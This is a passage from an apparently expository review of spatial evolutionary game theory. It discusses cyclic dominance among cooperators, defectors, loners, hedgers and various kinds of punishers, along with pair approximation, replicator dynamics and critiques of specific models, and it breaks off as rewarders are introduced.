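The simulations produced four phases. When b is close to 1, only cooperators and defectors survive, whatever the hedging cost. At higher temptation, α mostly decides the outcome:

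| Hedging cost | Surviving strategies |
|---|---|
| Low | C+D+H |
| A narrow intermediate band | C+D+L+H |
| High | C+D+L |

At α = 0.05, hedgers drive out loners at every temptation b where a loop exists, and at α = 0.40 loners drive out hedgers. At α = 0.22, loners survive at low b and hedgers at high b. Guo and colleagues don't explain why the result depends on b.

The early stages look similar at every information cost. Defectors invade cooperators, cooperators invade hedgers, and hedgers invade loners. Hedgers keep this direct advantage over loners for any α below 0.7, because two paired hedgers earn 1 − α each, which is more than σ. Loners nevertheless win when the cost is high. The payoffs in the table above suggest that this happens because the two strategies compete mainly to replace defectors, which hedgers do poorly at high cost.

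To confirm that the strategies cycle, Guo and colleagues counted how many sites switched from one strategy to another at each step and subtracted the switches in the opposite direction. At b = 1.5 and low α, defectors invaded cooperators, cooperators invaded hedgers and hedgers invaded defectors at equal net rates. At high α, loners took the place of hedgers in the cycle, again with equal net rates, and every rate involving hedgers was zero.

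If the shares are steady, each of the three strategies must gain as many sites as it loses, which forces the three net rates to be equal. The evidence for a cycle is therefore that this common rate is greater than zero, not that the rates are equal. In a steady mixture of only cooperators and defectors, the net rate between them would have to be zero.

In the four-strategy band, defectors lose sites to both hedgers and loners and regain them from cooperators. Hedgers also take a few sites from loners, but loners take more from defectors than they lose to hedgers, so all four strategies survive.

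The last simulation tested whether the result depends on a random start. Guo and colleagues set b = 2, the strongest temptation in the study, and surrounded three blocks with defectors on a 500 by 500 grid. One was a large block of cooperators, and the other two were small, one wrapped in a thin layer of hedgers and the other in a thin layer of loners. The text gives the hedging cost as 0.32, but a caption in the journal version gives 0.26. Defectors quickly invaded the large block. The two small blocks turned into mixtures of three strategies, which spread outwards in ripples until they covered the grid.

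### Pair approximation

Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with pair approximation, which replaces the simulation with a set of differential equations. The replicator equation tracks only the share of each strategy, while pair approximation also tracks how often any two strategies are neighbours. Four strategies form ten kinds of neighbouring pair, four matching and six mixed, each with its own equation.

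Suppose that half the players cooperate, half defect, and 40% of neighbouring pairs consist of two cooperators. A cooperator's neighbour is then a cooperator with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, against 0.5 under random mixing. So the method captures clustering. For anything larger than a pair, it assumes that

p(XYZ) = p(XY) p(YZ) / p(Y)

where p(XYZ) is the frequency of three players in a row with strategies X, Y and Z. In other words, once we know the middle player's strategy, the player on one side gives no information about the player on the other. In the example, three cooperators in a row have a frequency of 0.4 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.32.

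The probability that one player copies another depends on each player's three other neighbours. With four possible strategies, these six neighbours can form 4,096 arrangements. For each arrangement, the method calculates both players' payoffs and the copying probability, then weights that probability by how common the arrangement is. The sum of these weighted probabilities gives the rate at which one kind of pair turns into another.

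The phase diagram came out similar to the simulated one, with different boundaries. At b = 2 the equations gave three kinds of long-run behaviour:

| α | Surviving strategies | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | C+D+H | Shares repeat the same cycle forever |
| 0.32 | C+D+L+H | Shares repeat the same cycle forever |
| 0.40 | C+D+L | Small swings die out and the shares become steady |

Guo and colleagues conclude from this that, without spatial structure, only the hedgers' loop can keep the shares oscillating (the journal version adds "indefinitely").

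This conclusion is doubtful, partly because an earlier calculation contradicts the result for loners. Szabó and Hauert also applied pair approximation to the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, with the same σ and K, and found lasting oscillations above b = 1.467. Above about b = 1.85, the swings grew so large that chance would eliminate a strategy in any finite population. Once hedgers have died out, the model of Guo and colleagues is the same game, so at b = 2 it should show growing swings, not a steady state. Neither paper explains the difference. The earlier result has more support because it agrees with the swings in the simulations on random networks described in the previous section.

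The phrase "without spatial structure" is also misleading, because a population described by pair approximation still consists of players with four fixed neighbours who can cluster. The method leaves out short loops of connections, such as the squares of four sites that make up a lattice, so it describes a random network, which has few short loops, better than a lattice. Szabó and Fáth point out that it can fail badly on the square lattice. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with two strategies, it predicts that cooperators can withstand temptations up to 2 as the noise goes to zero, while the true limit is 1. With loners, it predicts population-wide oscillations that do not occur on the lattice.

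The hedgers' oscillations are therefore a prediction about random networks, on which Guo and colleagues ran no simulations. They also write that the shares oscillate on the lattice wherever there is a loop, but this is not true of the loner game on large grids.

### Hedgers in a well-mixed population

If "without spatial structure" meant a well-mixed population, hedgers could not keep a cycle going at all. Let c, d, l and h be the shares of cooperators, defectors, loners and hedgers. The average payoffs are

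π_C = c + h + σl

π_D = bc + σl

π_H = π_C − α(1 − l)

The last line follows from the payoff table, where a hedger earns exactly α less than a cooperator from every partner except a loner, and the same from a loner. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of hedgers to cooperators changes as

d/dt ln(h/c) = −α(1 − l)

This is negative as long as anybody plays. The ratio can only fall, so hedgers and cooperators cannot coexist in a steady mixture or a repeating cycle.

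Hedgers help cooperators for a time, and the cooperators are second-order free-riders because they benefit from hedging without contributing to it. Defectors earn less than cooperators when h > (b − 1)c, which at b = 1.5 means more than one hedger for every two cooperators. With α = 0.05, no loners and equal numbers of hedgers and cooperators at the start, the ratio of hedgers to cooperators drops to one half after about 14 units of time, and defectors then earn more than cooperators.

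On the lattice the ratio need not fall, because hedgers and cooperators have different neighbours. Defectors do well next to cooperators and disappear next to hedgers, so hedgers end up surrounded by players who cooperate with them.

### Is the hedger averse to risk?

Guo and colleagues describe hedgers as risk-averse players who give up some payoff to avoid exploitation. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, however, a player facing a defector earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. A hedger who detects a defector and switches to defection therefore gains nothing and still loses α.

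At α = 0.05, a cooperator earns 1 against a cooperator or a hedger and 0 against a defector. A hedger earns 0.95 and −0.05 against the same opponents. The hedger earns less in every case, and the gap between its good and bad outcomes is just as large, so no player would choose hedging as insurance, however much they disliked risk. The word "hedger" would fit a game in which the information reduced the buyer's own worst loss.

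The hedger's payment takes b away from the defector, so it works as a costly sanction. A peer punisher, who pays to fine each defector it meets, would produce the same payoffs against defectors if it paid α to impose a fine of b. Guo and colleagues come close to this reading when they suggest a biological parallel, in which immune cells patrol the body and punish malignant cells at a cost.

Unlike a peer punisher, a hedger loses α inspecting honest partners as well as defectors. When the defectors are gone, a peer punisher earns as much as a cooperator, but a hedger still earns less. Cooperators therefore keep replacing hedgers until defectors can invade again, and the cycle repeats.

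The criticism is about how the model is interpreted and doesn't invalidate the simulations, but it limits what they can tell us about people who buy information because they fear being cheated. Modelling such people requires a strict dilemma, in which being exploited (S) pays less than mutual defection (P). In a well-mixed population without loners, a hedger then earns d(P − S) − α more than a cooperator. Hedging therefore pays better than cooperating only when defectors are common enough, as one would expect of insurance. If P − S is 0.2 and α is 0.05, defectors must make up more than a quarter of the population.

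Even so, a rare hedger among defectors earns P − α, less than the P that defectors earn from one another. An infinite well-mixed population of defectors therefore resists hedgers in a strict dilemma as well. The loop can get past this point only if hedgers meet one another more often than they would by chance, or if some other force raises their numbers.

### Tit-for-Tat at a price

Szabó and Fáth had already described the loop of cooperators (C), defectors (D) and hedgers, with Tit-for-Tat (T) in place of hedgers. If T has no cost, it replaces defectors and the population usually ends as a mixture of T and C, which do equally well once everybody cooperates. In most spatial models, if b is high enough, any outside advantage for C over T turns this into a cycle in which T beats D, D beats C and C beats T. The advantage can come from the cost of constantly checking on partners, from education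 that encourages unconditional cooperation, or from the arrival of inexperienced newcomers. Guo and colleagues add the competition between this loop and the loners' loop.

In lattice models, Tit-for-Tat (T) players also need a neighbour of their own kind to spread. In *On the Role of External Constraints*, a lone T among defectors earns nothing, as do the defectors, but two neighbouring T players earn something from each other and start to spread. When cooperators are present, defectors who exploit them earn enough to invade T as well.

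Forcing some players to cooperate can reduce cooperation overall when Tit-for-Tat players are present. *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints* models a lattice where an outside authority makes players adopt unconditional cooperation with some probability. With only unconditional cooperators and defectors, this raises cooperation at any probability. With Tit-for-Tat players as well, on a lattice of two or more dimensions, a small probability lowers cooperation because the added cooperators give defectors somebody to exploit. The paper concludes that teaching more people to play Tit-for-Tat would work better.

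In a well-mixed population, chance can give costly Tit-for-Tat the initial boost it needs. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* models the repeated prisoner's dilemma in finite populations with mutation. Constant defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, so anyone who alone switches to another strategy does worse. The population still cycles from defection to Tit-for-Tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

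Mutation can also sustain a cycle without any chance events. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* adds mutation to the replicator equation and subtracts a fixed complexity cost from the payoff of Tit-for-Tat players. For some combinations of this cost and the mutation rate, the shares of the three strategies settle into a regular oscillation. One-way mutation between any two of the strategies is enough to produce it.

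### When information protects the buyer

*Reentrant phase transitions and defensive alliances in social dilemmas with informed strategies* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015), published five years before the hedger model, adds costly information to a strict dilemma on the square lattice. Each player earns 1 from mutual cooperation and loses p from mutual defection. An exploited cooperator loses g, which is greater than p, and the defector who exploits it earns 1 + g. An informed cooperator pays a fee, 0.3 in most runs, to learn the partner's strategy and refuses to play with defectors. The fee is insurance in the usual sense, since when g is 0.65, an informed cooperator who meets a defector loses 0.3 instead of the 0.65 an ordinary cooperator would lose.

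There are also informed defectors, who pay the same fee. They exploit cooperators and avoid the cost of mutual defection. As long as the fee is below p, the four strategies form two loops:

- Informed cooperators beat defectors, defectors beat cooperators, and cooperators beat informed cooperators.
- Informed cooperators beat informed defectors, informed defectors beat cooperators, and cooperators beat informed cooperators.

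The two loops share two members and differ only in the type of defector. The loop with informed defectors won when p was high, but the loop with ordinary defectors won when p was low, even though informed defectors beat ordinary ones directly. Both loops persisted together in a very narrow strip between these regions.

At p = 0.45 the outcome also depended on g. The loop with informed defectors won at low g, lost to the other loop at intermediate g, and won again at high g, a return to an earlier phase that physicists call reentrant. Changing g does not affect the contest between the two kinds of defector.

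The speed of the loops explains this. At intermediate g, ordinary defectors invade cooperators much faster than informed defectors do, so the strategies in their loop replace one another more quickly. Informed defectors at the edge of that loop then more often meet informed cooperators, who beat them. Szolnoki and Perc checked this by letting each loop develop on its own half of a grid and then removing the wall between them. At g = 0.65, the faster loop pushed back the slower one within about 500 steps. At g = 0.95, where the loops were equally fast, the informed defectors' direct advantage decided the outcome, but this took almost ten times as long.

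Hedgers and loners each form a loop with cooperators and defectors, and the two loops compete. Hedgers beat loners one against one but still lose to them when information is expensive. This may be partly because the loops run at different speeds, but Guo and colleagues did not run a split-grid test that could show it.

Raising g makes defection more profitable, yet it also lowered the share of defectors within each loop and raised that of informed cooperators. The same kind of reversal occurs in the loner game when b rises. A very high fee, above 0.64, eliminated the loop with informed defectors.

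These models assume that information is always correct. Szolnoki and Chen dropped this assumption in one of the models they used to test reluctant learners. In that model, conditional cooperators detect a defector only with some probability, and deceitful defectors bear a cost to hide what they are. If detection is reliable enough, conditional cooperators beat ordinary defectors, ordinary defectors beat deceitful ones because they avoid the cost of hiding, and deceitful defectors beat conditional cooperators. This cycle depends on a cost to deceitful defectors, whereas the cycle in the hedger model depends on a cost to the player who checks.

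Protection can also be a public good. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which defectors raise the probability of a disaster that hurts the whole group. Protective cooperators contribute to the common pool like other cooperators and pay an extra cost k to reduce that probability for everyone, defectors included. The protection works only if the group has a quorum of at least two protective cooperators.

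A protective cooperator earns LωΨ − k more than an ordinary cooperator. L is the loss in a disaster, ω is the fraction of the risk that protection removes, and Ψ is the probability that this player's participation completes the quorum, weighted by the risk in such groups. With the same co-players, a hedger always earns less than a cooperator, but a protective cooperator can earn more if the group is one short of the quorum.

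A lone protective cooperator among defectors faces much the same obstacle as a lone hedger, because it bears a cost and changes nothing. In this model, more effective protection does not help such a cooperator spread. Once protective cooperators are common enough, they can coexist stably with defectors. For some parameter values, this mixture, full cooperation and full defection are all stable, and the starting shares of the strategies determine which one the population reaches.

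## When does punishing defectors lead to a cycle?

Whether punishment leads to a cycle depends largely on how punishers pay for it. A peer punisher (P) pays for each defector it meets. A pool punisher (O) pays a fixed fee in advance, as taxpayers do for a police force, so, like a hedger, it still earns less than a plain cooperator once the defectors are gone.

### What each kind of punisher pays

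Both models add punishers to the public goods game on the square lattice, with groups of five and noise K = 0.5. In the formulas, N counts the players of each strategy among the other four members of a group. The peer version comes from Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*:

Π_C = r(N_C + N_P + 1)/5 − 1

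Π_P = Π_C − γN_D/4

Π_D = r(N_C + N_P)/5 − βN_P/4

Each punisher pays γ/4 to fine a defector β/4, and the fines add up. The pool version comes from Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*. A cooperator's payoff has the same form as before, with N_O in place of N_P, and the other two payoffs are

Π_O = Π_C − γ

Π_D = r(N_C + N_O)/5 − β if the group contains a pool punisher, and rN_C/5 if it does not

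One pool punisher is enough to trigger the full fine, and further ones add nothing to it.

Summing over a player's five groups, two of which it shares with any given neighbour, gives the total cost to a punisher and the total fine on a defector next to it:

| Position of the punisher | Peer: cost | Peer: fine | Pool: cost | Pool: fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defectors nearby | 0 | – | 5γ | – |
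| Next to a lone defector among punishers | 0.5γ | 5β | 5γ | 5β |
| On a straight border with defectors | 1.75γ | 1.75β | 5γ | 4β |
| Alone among defectors | 5γ | 0.5β | 5γ | 2β |

Each punisher loses least when punishing an isolated defector, because twelve punishers share the cost while the whole fine falls on one player. A lone punisher among defectors bears the whole cost while the fines are spread over many players, so peer punishment has trouble spreading when punishers are rare.

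### Why peer punishers win without a loop

In a well-mixed population, second-order free-riding leaves everybody defecting. On the lattice, Helbing and colleagues found that punishers can eliminate both rivals.

One of their runs, with r = 4.4 and β = γ = 0.1, started with equal numbers of plain cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and defectors who punish other defectors. After 10 steps, defectors were the most common. After 100 steps, plain cooperators were ahead because their clusters earned high payoffs, and the punishing defectors had almost disappeared. By step 500, plain cooperators and punishers occupied separate patches with defectors in between. By step 2,000, the plain cooperators were gone, and a few defectors survived among a large majority of punishers.

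The separation protects the punishers because a plain cooperator can free-ride only on punishers in its own group. Patches small enough to contain no defectors soon become uniform by random copying. After that, plain cooperators and punishers are in indirect territorial competition. Each fights the defectors separately, and the strategy that does better against them gains the ground that the other loses.

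The table suggests that punishers do better because they are more likely to convert lone defectors, which is mainly how defectors enter cooperative areas. At r = 4.4, a lone defector among plain cooperators earns 17.6 and its neighbours earn 15.24. Among punishers, it earns 17.1 and they earn 15.19. In a single encounter, a neighbour converts the defector with a probability of about 1% in the first case and 2% in the second. The defector is still likely to spread in both cases, but small differences accumulate over thousands of steps. On a straight border, punishers have no advantage over plain cooperators, because a fine equal to the cost lowers the payoffs of punisher and defector by the same amount.

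The outcome can change abruptly with the fine, since punishers need only a slight advantage over plain cooperators to displace them. At a synergy factor of r = 3.8, cooperators and defectors coexist without punishment. Perc and colleagues report that a large enough fine replaces this mix with one of defectors and punishers in a single jump, provided that the cost of punishing, γ, is below about 0.65. Raising the fine β further reduces the share of defectors smoothly, reaching zero at β = 0.326 when γ = 0.1. Peer punishment can eliminate defectors at any synergy factor if the fine is large enough.

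Once the defectors are gone, plain cooperators and punishers earn the same, and each player copies its neighbours at random, as in the voter model from physics. Patches grow extremely slowly, so Helbing and colleagues needed up to 10 million steps on a grid of 400 by 400 players. They attribute the punishers' eventual victory to their majority when the defectors disappear. That majority only makes victory likely, because in the voter model a strategy's chance of taking over equals its current share.

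Rare mutations make the outcome more certain because they keep producing a few defectors, which give punishers an advantage over plain cooperators and greatly speed up the spread of punishers. The result also held in groups of up to 25 players and on random networks with four neighbours per player.

At these costs, then, plain cooperators never beat punishers, and the third step of a cycle is missing.

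### When peer punishment is expensive

The third step can appear in a limited form if punishing is very expensive. In Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, one version of the model charges peer punishers the full γ for each defector and fines defectors the full β for each punisher. Both are four times as high as in the formulas above. At r = 2 and γ = 0.8, the outcomes are:

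| Fine β | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.997 | Defectors win, and also beat punishers directly |
| 0.997 to 1.48 | Defectors usually win, although punishers beat them one against one |
| 1.48 to 2.10 | D+C+P |
| Above 2.10 | Punishers win |

In the middle two rows, punishment lowers the payoffs of both punishers and defectors on the border. At β = 1.6, a punisher on a straight border with defectors earns −3.4 and the defector facing it earns −8.4. A plain cooperator in the punisher's place would earn 2.2, so plain cooperators spread along the border in a layer one player thick. Behind this layer, they drift into the punishers' territory by random copying. Where they happen to gather near the border, nobody punishes the defectors, who then break through.

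If the cooperators cover the whole border, the defectors advance until no punishers remain, and then eliminate the cooperators too. At a higher fine, the cooperators cover only part of the border, so defectors advance in some places and punishers in others, and all three strategies persist. Whether defectors take over in the first case also depends on chance, because a small colony of punishers that outlives the cooperators can spread again. This is more likely on larger grids.

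The literature is inconsistent about whether peer punishment produces a cycle. The 2014 review by Szolnoki and colleagues states that punishment alone produces one on a lattice, with plain cooperators invading punishers. The paper on pool punishment, which shares two authors with the review, states that a cyclic phase cannot occur with peer punishment. When punishing greatly lowers the punisher's own payoff, plain cooperators gain on punishers, but only next to defectors. This partly reconciles the two statements, since the relation is weaker than in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats the next wherever they meet.

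### Defectors who punish other defectors

The fourth strategy in Helbing and colleagues' model, the "immoralist", contributes nothing but pays to fine other defectors. Immoralists never earn more than ordinary defectors with the same partners, and they usually die out within about a hundred steps.

Defectors who punish other defectors survive in a small parameter region where punishers give up very little payoff to punish. At r = 3.5, β = 0.12 and γ = 0.005, plain cooperators disappeared within 250 steps. The two kinds of punisher then outlasted the ordinary defectors, who were gone by step 12,000. Punishing defectors can compete with ordinary defectors only if they have cooperative punishers nearby to exploit. They help those cooperators in return by adding to the fines on ordinary defectors.

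This mutual support is fragile. Punishing defectors do worse if the fine rises, because they pay fines themselves, or if the cost of punishing rises. The support also involves only two strategies and does not form a cycle.

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, studied a population of cooperators, defectors, and defectors who punish. Cooperation did not rise steadily with the fine, and a heavier fine could return the population to a phase seen at lower fines. When the punishers were cooperators instead, a heavier fine always raised cooperation.

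### How a standing fee closes the loop

A pool punisher earns 5γ less than a plain cooperator in the same position even when there are no defectors, so cooperators always invade pool punishers when only those two strategies are present. Since pool punishers can beat defectors and defectors can beat cooperators, all three steps of a cycle are possible.

Whether a cycle appears depends on the size of the fine. At r = 2 and a fee of γ = 0.01, Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc found four phases as the fine rises: D, D+O, O, and finally D+C+O, where the strategies cycle.

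When the fine is small, defectors win. With a somewhat larger fine, pool punishers survive in compact clusters, as cooperators do without punishment at a higher r. With a still larger fine, the punishers eliminate the defectors. Payoffs along a straight border between the two give an estimate of this threshold. A pool punisher there earns 3.6r − 5 − 5γ, and the defector facing it earns 1.4r − 4β. At r = 2, the punisher earns more when β exceeds 0.15 + 1.25γ. The simulated boundary between D and O has the same slope in the limit of low noise.

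An even heavier fine brings the defectors back because it lets plain cooperators survive. Under a moderate fine, defectors wipe out the cooperators early, and only punishers remain. A heavier fine weakens the defectors so much that cooperators near the punishers survive too. These cooperators pay no fee for punishing, so they gradually replace the punishers. The replacement is slow because their advantage is small. At γ = 0.01, a cooperator earns only 0.05 more than a punisher and wins a direct encounter with probability 0.525, against 0.475 for the punisher. Once a patch has lost its punishers, nobody there fines defectors, and at r = 2 defectors easily invade it. Punishers then invade the defectors.

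From that point, raising the fine reduces the share of pool punishers, and all three strategies survive however large the fine becomes. The three-rate formula from the first section predicts that cooperators benefit, because a heavier fine speeds up the punishers' invasion of defectors and the gain goes to the strategy that beats punishers. Raising the fee can increase the share of punishers.

The pure O phase is less secure than the pure P phase of the peer model. It lasts because the cooperators have died out and copying cannot bring them back. A cooperator introduced later would earn more than its neighbours, whereas among peer punishers it would earn the same.

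The sequence of phases also depends on the fee γ. At γ = 0.1 the pure O phase is missing, and the population jumps from D+O to a cycle. Above γ = 0.113 an O phase appears again, and above γ = 0.212 there is no D+O phase. At γ = 0.1, small grids can end up with only punishers, while large grids show the cycle. A later section covers this problem.

### When a mixture takes part in the loop

At r = 3.5, defectors (D) and pool punishers (O) coexist more easily, and their mixture can act as a single strategy in a cycle. With γ = 0.4, this happens at fines between 0.607 and 0.660. Defectors invade areas of plain cooperators, cooperators invade the D+O mixture, and the mixture invades areas of pure defectors.

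Cooperators can enter the mixture of punishers and defectors because the punishers hold back the defectors, and cooperators benefit from this without giving up any payoff to punish. Once they have replaced the punishers, they lose to the defectors at r = 3.5, because cooperators need an r of at least 3.74 to survive without help. Only defectors remain, and clusters of punishers can then spread among them and restore the mixture.

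This phase rarely appears from a random start, even on grids more than 5,000 players wide, because the cooperators die out before the mixture forms. The population then settles into D+O, which looks stable. But when Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc placed a block of about 10 by 10 cooperators in the D+O population, the cycle slowly developed and persisted.

In an interval of higher fines, up to β = 1.30, chance determines which strategy takes over. The shares of the three strategies swing more widely and more slowly each time until one strategy dies out. If cooperators die out first, pool punishers take over the grid. If punishers die out first, defectors take over, because cooperators cannot survive without punishers.

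Above 1.30 the ordinary cycle of D, C and O persists, but near that value defectors hold almost the whole grid. Islands of punishers grow among the defectors, while islands of cooperators shrink. A cooperator island usually disappears unless it touches a growing punisher island, in which case the cooperators quickly overrun the punishers. Defectors then break up the enlarged cooperator island, and the process repeats as long as some punishers survive.

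When r = 3.8, cooperators and defectors coexist without punishers (C+D), so pool punishers first have to displace the cooperators. Like peer punishers, they do this through indirect territorial competition, and the population jumps to a mixture of defectors and pool punishers (D+O). The share of defectors is lowest at the heaviest fine that still sustains this mixture. Raising the fine further increases defection and brings back the cycle between D, C and the D+O mixture. If the fee is 0.1, a still heavier fine eliminates the pool punishers and returns the population to C+D.

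### Peer and pool punishers in the same population

According to Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, Sigmund and colleagues showed in 2010 that when a well-mixed population includes both peer and pool punishers, peer punishers prevail unless plain cooperators also pay fines.

On the lattice, the result depends on the cost of peer punishment. In the high-cost version described above, pool punishers died out at all three synergy factors tested (2, 3.5 and 3.8). A peer punisher surrounded by defectors bears a much higher cost than a pool punisher, but where defectors are rare, peer punishers bear almost none. There they replace pool punishers, as plain cooperators would, and unlike plain cooperators they can then defend the territory against defectors.

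Pool punishers survive only when peer punishment is weak, with costs and fines a quarter as large. Sometimes peer and pool punishers cancel each other out and defectors win.

The weak case can also produce two competing cycles, according to the 2014 review by Szolnoki and colleagues. One consists of D, C and O, and the other of D, P and O, presumably with peer punishers in the cooperators' role. In the review's simulation, the cycle with peer punishers invaded the other one when they met.

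Pool punishers do better if they can also fine second-order free-riders, who cooperate but do not contribute to punishment. An institution can do this more easily than individuals can, because fees are due in advance and it is clear who has not paid. Under peer punishment, a plain cooperator and a punisher behave identically when there is no defector to punish.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) models a fund that fines every defector on the lattice. In each group, plain cooperators pay a fraction δ of the fine β, and pool punishers pay a fee γ. Whichever of these two strategies pays less eliminates the other. With γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and r = 4, plain cooperators won at β = 1.99 and punishers won at β = 2.01.

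No cycle forms in Perc's model because the comparison between punishers and cooperators is the same everywhere on the grid. The fund could cover its costs only after the plain cooperators had disappeared, but it could sometimes do so when defectors made up half the population.

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found that most participants chose pool over peer punishment when those who did not help to punish were punished too.

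### Punishment when players can stay out

Loners can give peer punishers the start that they otherwise lack in a well-mixed population. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, combined the optional public goods game with peer punishment in a population of 100. They used groups of five, r = 3, σ = 1, a fine of 1 for each punisher and a cost of 0.3 for each defector. Mutations were as rare as in Traulsen and Hauert's model of the loners' cycle, so a single strategy nearly always filled the population. It spent its time as follows:

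| Game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |

The probabilities that a single newcomer takes over explain the first row. A defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.08, and a loner takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.25. A cooperator and a punisher each take over a population of loners with probability 0.07, because groups are then so small that punishing lowers a punisher's payoff only slightly.

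The population soon cycles again if cooperators take over, but if punishers take over, they last much longer because defectors and loners cannot invade. Only a cooperator can replace the punishers, by chance, with probability 0.01, and this happens even less often in a larger population.

Punishers interrupt the loners' cycle for long periods but do not end it. In the compulsory game, a population of defectors cannot escape defection because a lone punisher cannot spread among them.

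Stricter punishment did not help. When punishers also fined loners as heavily as defectors, the punishers' share of the time fell from 72% to 40%. Fining plain cooperators who failed to punish made almost no difference, because cooperators, defectors and punishers were rarely present at the same time. In the simulations in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021), the loop also returns, with more loners than before, when every player can punish any other, including cooperators.

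The option to stay out helps pool punishers less. According to *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015), pool punishment rarely emerged in earlier models of very large populations, even when participation was optional, because of second-order free-riders.

### Punishment funded by a tax

Another solution is to make everybody contribute to the cost of punishing. In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, every member of a group pays a tax T, defectors included, and the punishers in the group divide the proceeds. A punisher pays a fixed amount G_P per group and fines each defector β. The model thus combines the standing fee of pool punishment with the cumulative fines of peer punishment. If a group of five contains n punishers, then

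Π_P = Π_C − G_P + 5T/n

The difference between a punisher's payoff and a plain cooperator's therefore depends on how many punishers share the tax. If the tax T exceeds the cost G_P, punishers earn more than plain cooperators even when all five members punish. This explains why punishing cooperators could take over in the simulations almost regardless of r once the tax exceeded the cost.

With G_P = 1 and T = 0.2, a sole punisher in a group breaks even, two punishers each lose 0.5, and five each lose 0.8. Plain cooperators therefore beat punishers wherever punishers are common, which makes a cycle possible. At r = 3.2 and β = 0.9, defectors beat plain cooperators, plain cooperators beat punishing cooperators, and punishing cooperators beat defectors. When the grid started as three large blocks, the borders between them turned into rotating spirals that filled it.

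At β = 0.9, making the public good less productive by lowering r from a high value first reduced the share of cooperators and then left only defectors. Lowering r further produced the three-strategy cycle, which restored a substantial amount of cooperation. Within the cycle, the share of punishers rose as r fell. This is another case of survival of the weakest, because a lower r strengthens defectors against cooperators, which benefits the punishers that beat defectors.

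A heavier fine could also end the cycle, unlike with pool punishment at r = 2. With T = 0.3 and r = 3.6, the three strategies abruptly began to coexist at β = 0.27. As β rose further, the defectors declined smoothly to zero, leaving the two cooperative strategies. At this tax, a lone punisher earns more than a plain cooperator, but two or more punishers each earn less, so neither strategy can easily eliminate the other.

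Lee and colleagues also included punishing defectors and found a phase in which defectors, punishing defectors and punishing cooperators coexist without cycling, so the survival of three strategies is not enough to show a cycle. As r rises, punishing cooperators gradually take over from punishing defectors, which then die out.

### Punishment that adapts

In all these models, the fine is constant. A cycle may not form if players instead punish more when defectors succeed and less when they fail. Perc and colleagues describe a lattice model in which players adjust their sanctions in this way to neighbouring defectors. Once the defectors are gone, punishers no longer bear a cost, so second-order free-riders gain nothing by not punishing. When punishing cost as much as the fine, cooperation was possible down to r = 2.48, compared with 3.74 without punishment.

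Adaptation can also cause oscillations by itself. Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, modelled a well-mixed population with only cooperators and defectors. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. In a mixed pair, the defector earns (1 − y)T and the cooperator S + ηyT, where T and S are the payoffs without punishment, y is its intensity between 0 and 1, and η measures how well it compensates the cooperator. If x is the share of cooperators, the equations are

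dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(1 − (1 − y)T) + (1 − x)(S + ηyT)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x − θx)

Under the second equation, punishment strengthens when cooperators are scarce and weakens when they are common. With θ = 1, the switch happens when cooperators make up half the population.

Suppose that T = 2 and S = −0.6, which is a strict prisoner's dilemma without punishment. When most players defect, y rises until cooperation pays better. Cooperators then spread, punishment relaxes, and defectors return. The long-run result depends on η:

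| Compensation η | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everybody defects despite full punishment |
| 0.4 | Cooperation and punishment oscillate |
| 0.6 | Closed orbits whose size depends on the start |
| 0.8 | Half the players cooperate, with y = 4/9 |

In the equations used by Ke and colleagues, the oscillations at η = 0.4 keep widening rather than settling into the limit cycle they report, which would be a single repeating loop that the population approaches from different starting points. This follows from the first section's test, which compares the rates at which rare strategies grow and decline and also works for the four extreme states here (all or no cooperators, with full or no punishment). At η = 0.4 the product of the growth rates is 0.2 and the product of the decline rates is 0.6, so the swings widen and the population stays longer and longer near each extreme. For these values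 of T and S, the equations have no isolated closed loop at any η, and the shares repeat exactly only at η = 0.6.

Whether or not the oscillation repeats exactly, it comes from changes in the intensity of punishment, not from a cycle among strategies. Only cooperators and defectors compete, and the intensity determines which of them earns more. There is no third strategy that beats defectors and then loses to cooperators. There are also no second-order free-riders, because no player gives up payoff to punish. If the intensity stayed fixed at any value, the share of cooperators would move steadily to a resting point. In contrast, the loop of defectors, cooperators and pool punishers continues even though the fine and the fee are fixed.

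## What does rewarding cooperators do, alone and combined with punishment?

Players can reward contributors instead of fining defectors. A rewarding cooperator (R) puts 1 into the common pool and gives up further payoff so that every other contributor in its group receives a bonus. Plain cooperators (C) receive these bonuses without giving any, so they are second-order free-riders here too. A rewarder gives up the most payoff once the defectors are gone, because everyone in its group has earned a bonus, whereas a peer punisher then no longer gives up payoff to punish.

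### The payoffs and the loop

Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, added rewarders to the game on the square lattice, with groups of five and noise K = 0.5 as in the punishment models. In the same notation, the payoffs are

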